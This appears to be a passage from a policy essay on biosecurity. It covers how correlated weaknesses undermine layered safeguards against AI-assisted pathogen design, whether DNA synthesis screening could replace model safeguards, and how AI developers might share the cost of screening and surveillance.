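Suppose 100 people attempt an attack and meet two barriers, each of which stops 80 per cent of them. If the barriers fail independently, 20 people get past the first and 4 of those get past the second. But if both barriers have the same weakness, the 20 who get past one may also get past the other.

| How the failures overlap | People who get past both barriers |
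|---|---|
| The barriers fail independently | 4 |
| Ten skilled people can get past either barrier, and luck decides for the other 90 | About 11 |
| The same 20 people can get past both | 20 |

Each barrier stops 80 people in every row, so testing the barriers separately wouldn't show which row is correct. In the middle row, ten of the eleven people who remain are skilled, so the barriers have reduced the danger by a smaller proportion than the number of people.

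Adding barriers makes the possible error much larger. Nine independent barriers that each stopped 80 per cent of attempts would let through about one in two million. If 5 per cent of attackers had the money and skill to get past all nine, the true figure would be at least one in twenty. RAND makes no such calculation and doesn't claim that its measures are independent, but anyone who uses such a calculation to justify a release is assuming that the safeguards are independent.

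There are good reasons to expect safeguards to share weaknesses. An AI company's filter and a DNA supplier's software may rely on the same list of dangerous organisms, so a design missing from the list could pass both. NIST will maintain one list and one algorithm for identifying worrying sequences, which will raise standards at suppliers that screen poorly but could cause all suppliers to miss the same sequences. A cut in one government's budget could weaken several safeguards at once. RAND also describes the danger of an AI model helping people get round controls on materials, in which case removing the model's safeguards weakens those controls too.

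Multiple safeguards are most useful when they rely on different information and stop different people. Sewage testing, for example, can work even if nobody recognised a DNA order as dangerous. The best way to find weaknesses that safeguards share is to have a trusted team try to get through several of them in one exercise and to keep the results private.

### Could physical controls replace model safeguards?

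Some people argue that safeguards on models don't matter much, because nobody can make a virus out of text. They think governments should control the materials needed to make one and let developers publish what they like. The argument has merit, because physical controls work whether a model is open or closed, and even against people who use no AI.

Whether screening makes model safeguards unnecessary depends on how complete it is. Suppose model safeguards deny adequate help to 60 of 100 would-be attackers, and screening independently stops 70 per cent of those who get help. Twelve attackers would then get through, compared with 30 if screening were the only protection. If screening stopped 99 per cent, dropping the model safeguards would raise the number getting through only from 0.4 to 1, and a government might reasonably decide that the benefits of open weights were worth that increase.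 Current screening is far below that level, since many suppliers are not covered by any law.

Skilled attackers are a weaker reason to keep model safeguards. A state programme can probably make its own materials, and it can also remove refusals or train its own model, so neither controls on materials nor model safeguards are likely to stop it. A trained scientist who has a legitimate laboratory and passes every customer check is the more relevant case. This scientist may already have the materials and lack only expertise in a particular technique, which is where a capable model could help most.

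The timelines are a reason not to rely on physical controls yet. The US policy won't be in full force until October 2027, the industry targets are for 2030, and RAND cautions that some of its measures will take years to build, test and implement. Open-weight models catch up with hosted ones within months. A developer who publishes a dangerous model in early 2027 because screening will eventually stop misuse would be doing so before that screening is fully in place.

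Better physical controls could justify more open releases once independent tests showed that the controls worked. Developers who want to publish model weights therefore have their own reason to improve them.

### Who should pay

The burden currently falls mostly on people who don't make AI models. DNA suppliers pay for screening and presumably pass some of the cost on to scientists. Esvelt expects the new policy to give institutions' biosafety officers much more work. Taxpayers fund NIST and most disease surveillance, and charities such as Sentinel Bio, where Monrad and colleagues work, pay for some of the research.

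In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis) joined scientists and former officials in signing an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They were right to support mandatory screening, but the policy is convenient for AI companies. ChinaTalk sees an advantage in the burden falling mainly on DNA suppliers and only lightly on AI development.

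Taxes should probably fund most outbreak detection and medical response, since everyone benefits and natural pandemics would justify much of the spending anyway. Developers have a stronger duty to pay for the extra work their models create. If a new model can design sequences that existing screening software misses, someone has to find the gap and update the software. Unless the developer contributes, suppliers who had no say in the release have to pay for that work.

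A charge could apply to any model, open or hosted, that exceeds a threshold for biological capability. Charging every developer who publishes weights would be unfair, because most open models add no biological risk and many of their developers earn nothing from them. Developers of hosted models already pay to monitor their users and could get credit for that work if they share what they find. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor private copies, so their payments could fund screening and surveillance.

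Some of the most useful contributions are non-financial. For example, a developer could give DNA suppliers a defender-first window, meaning access to a model before its public release, and also cover the cost of their tests. A small developer might use a public grant to do this. No contribution should entitle a developer to publish a model that fails a safety test, because contributing to disease surveillance doesn't undo the release of the weights.
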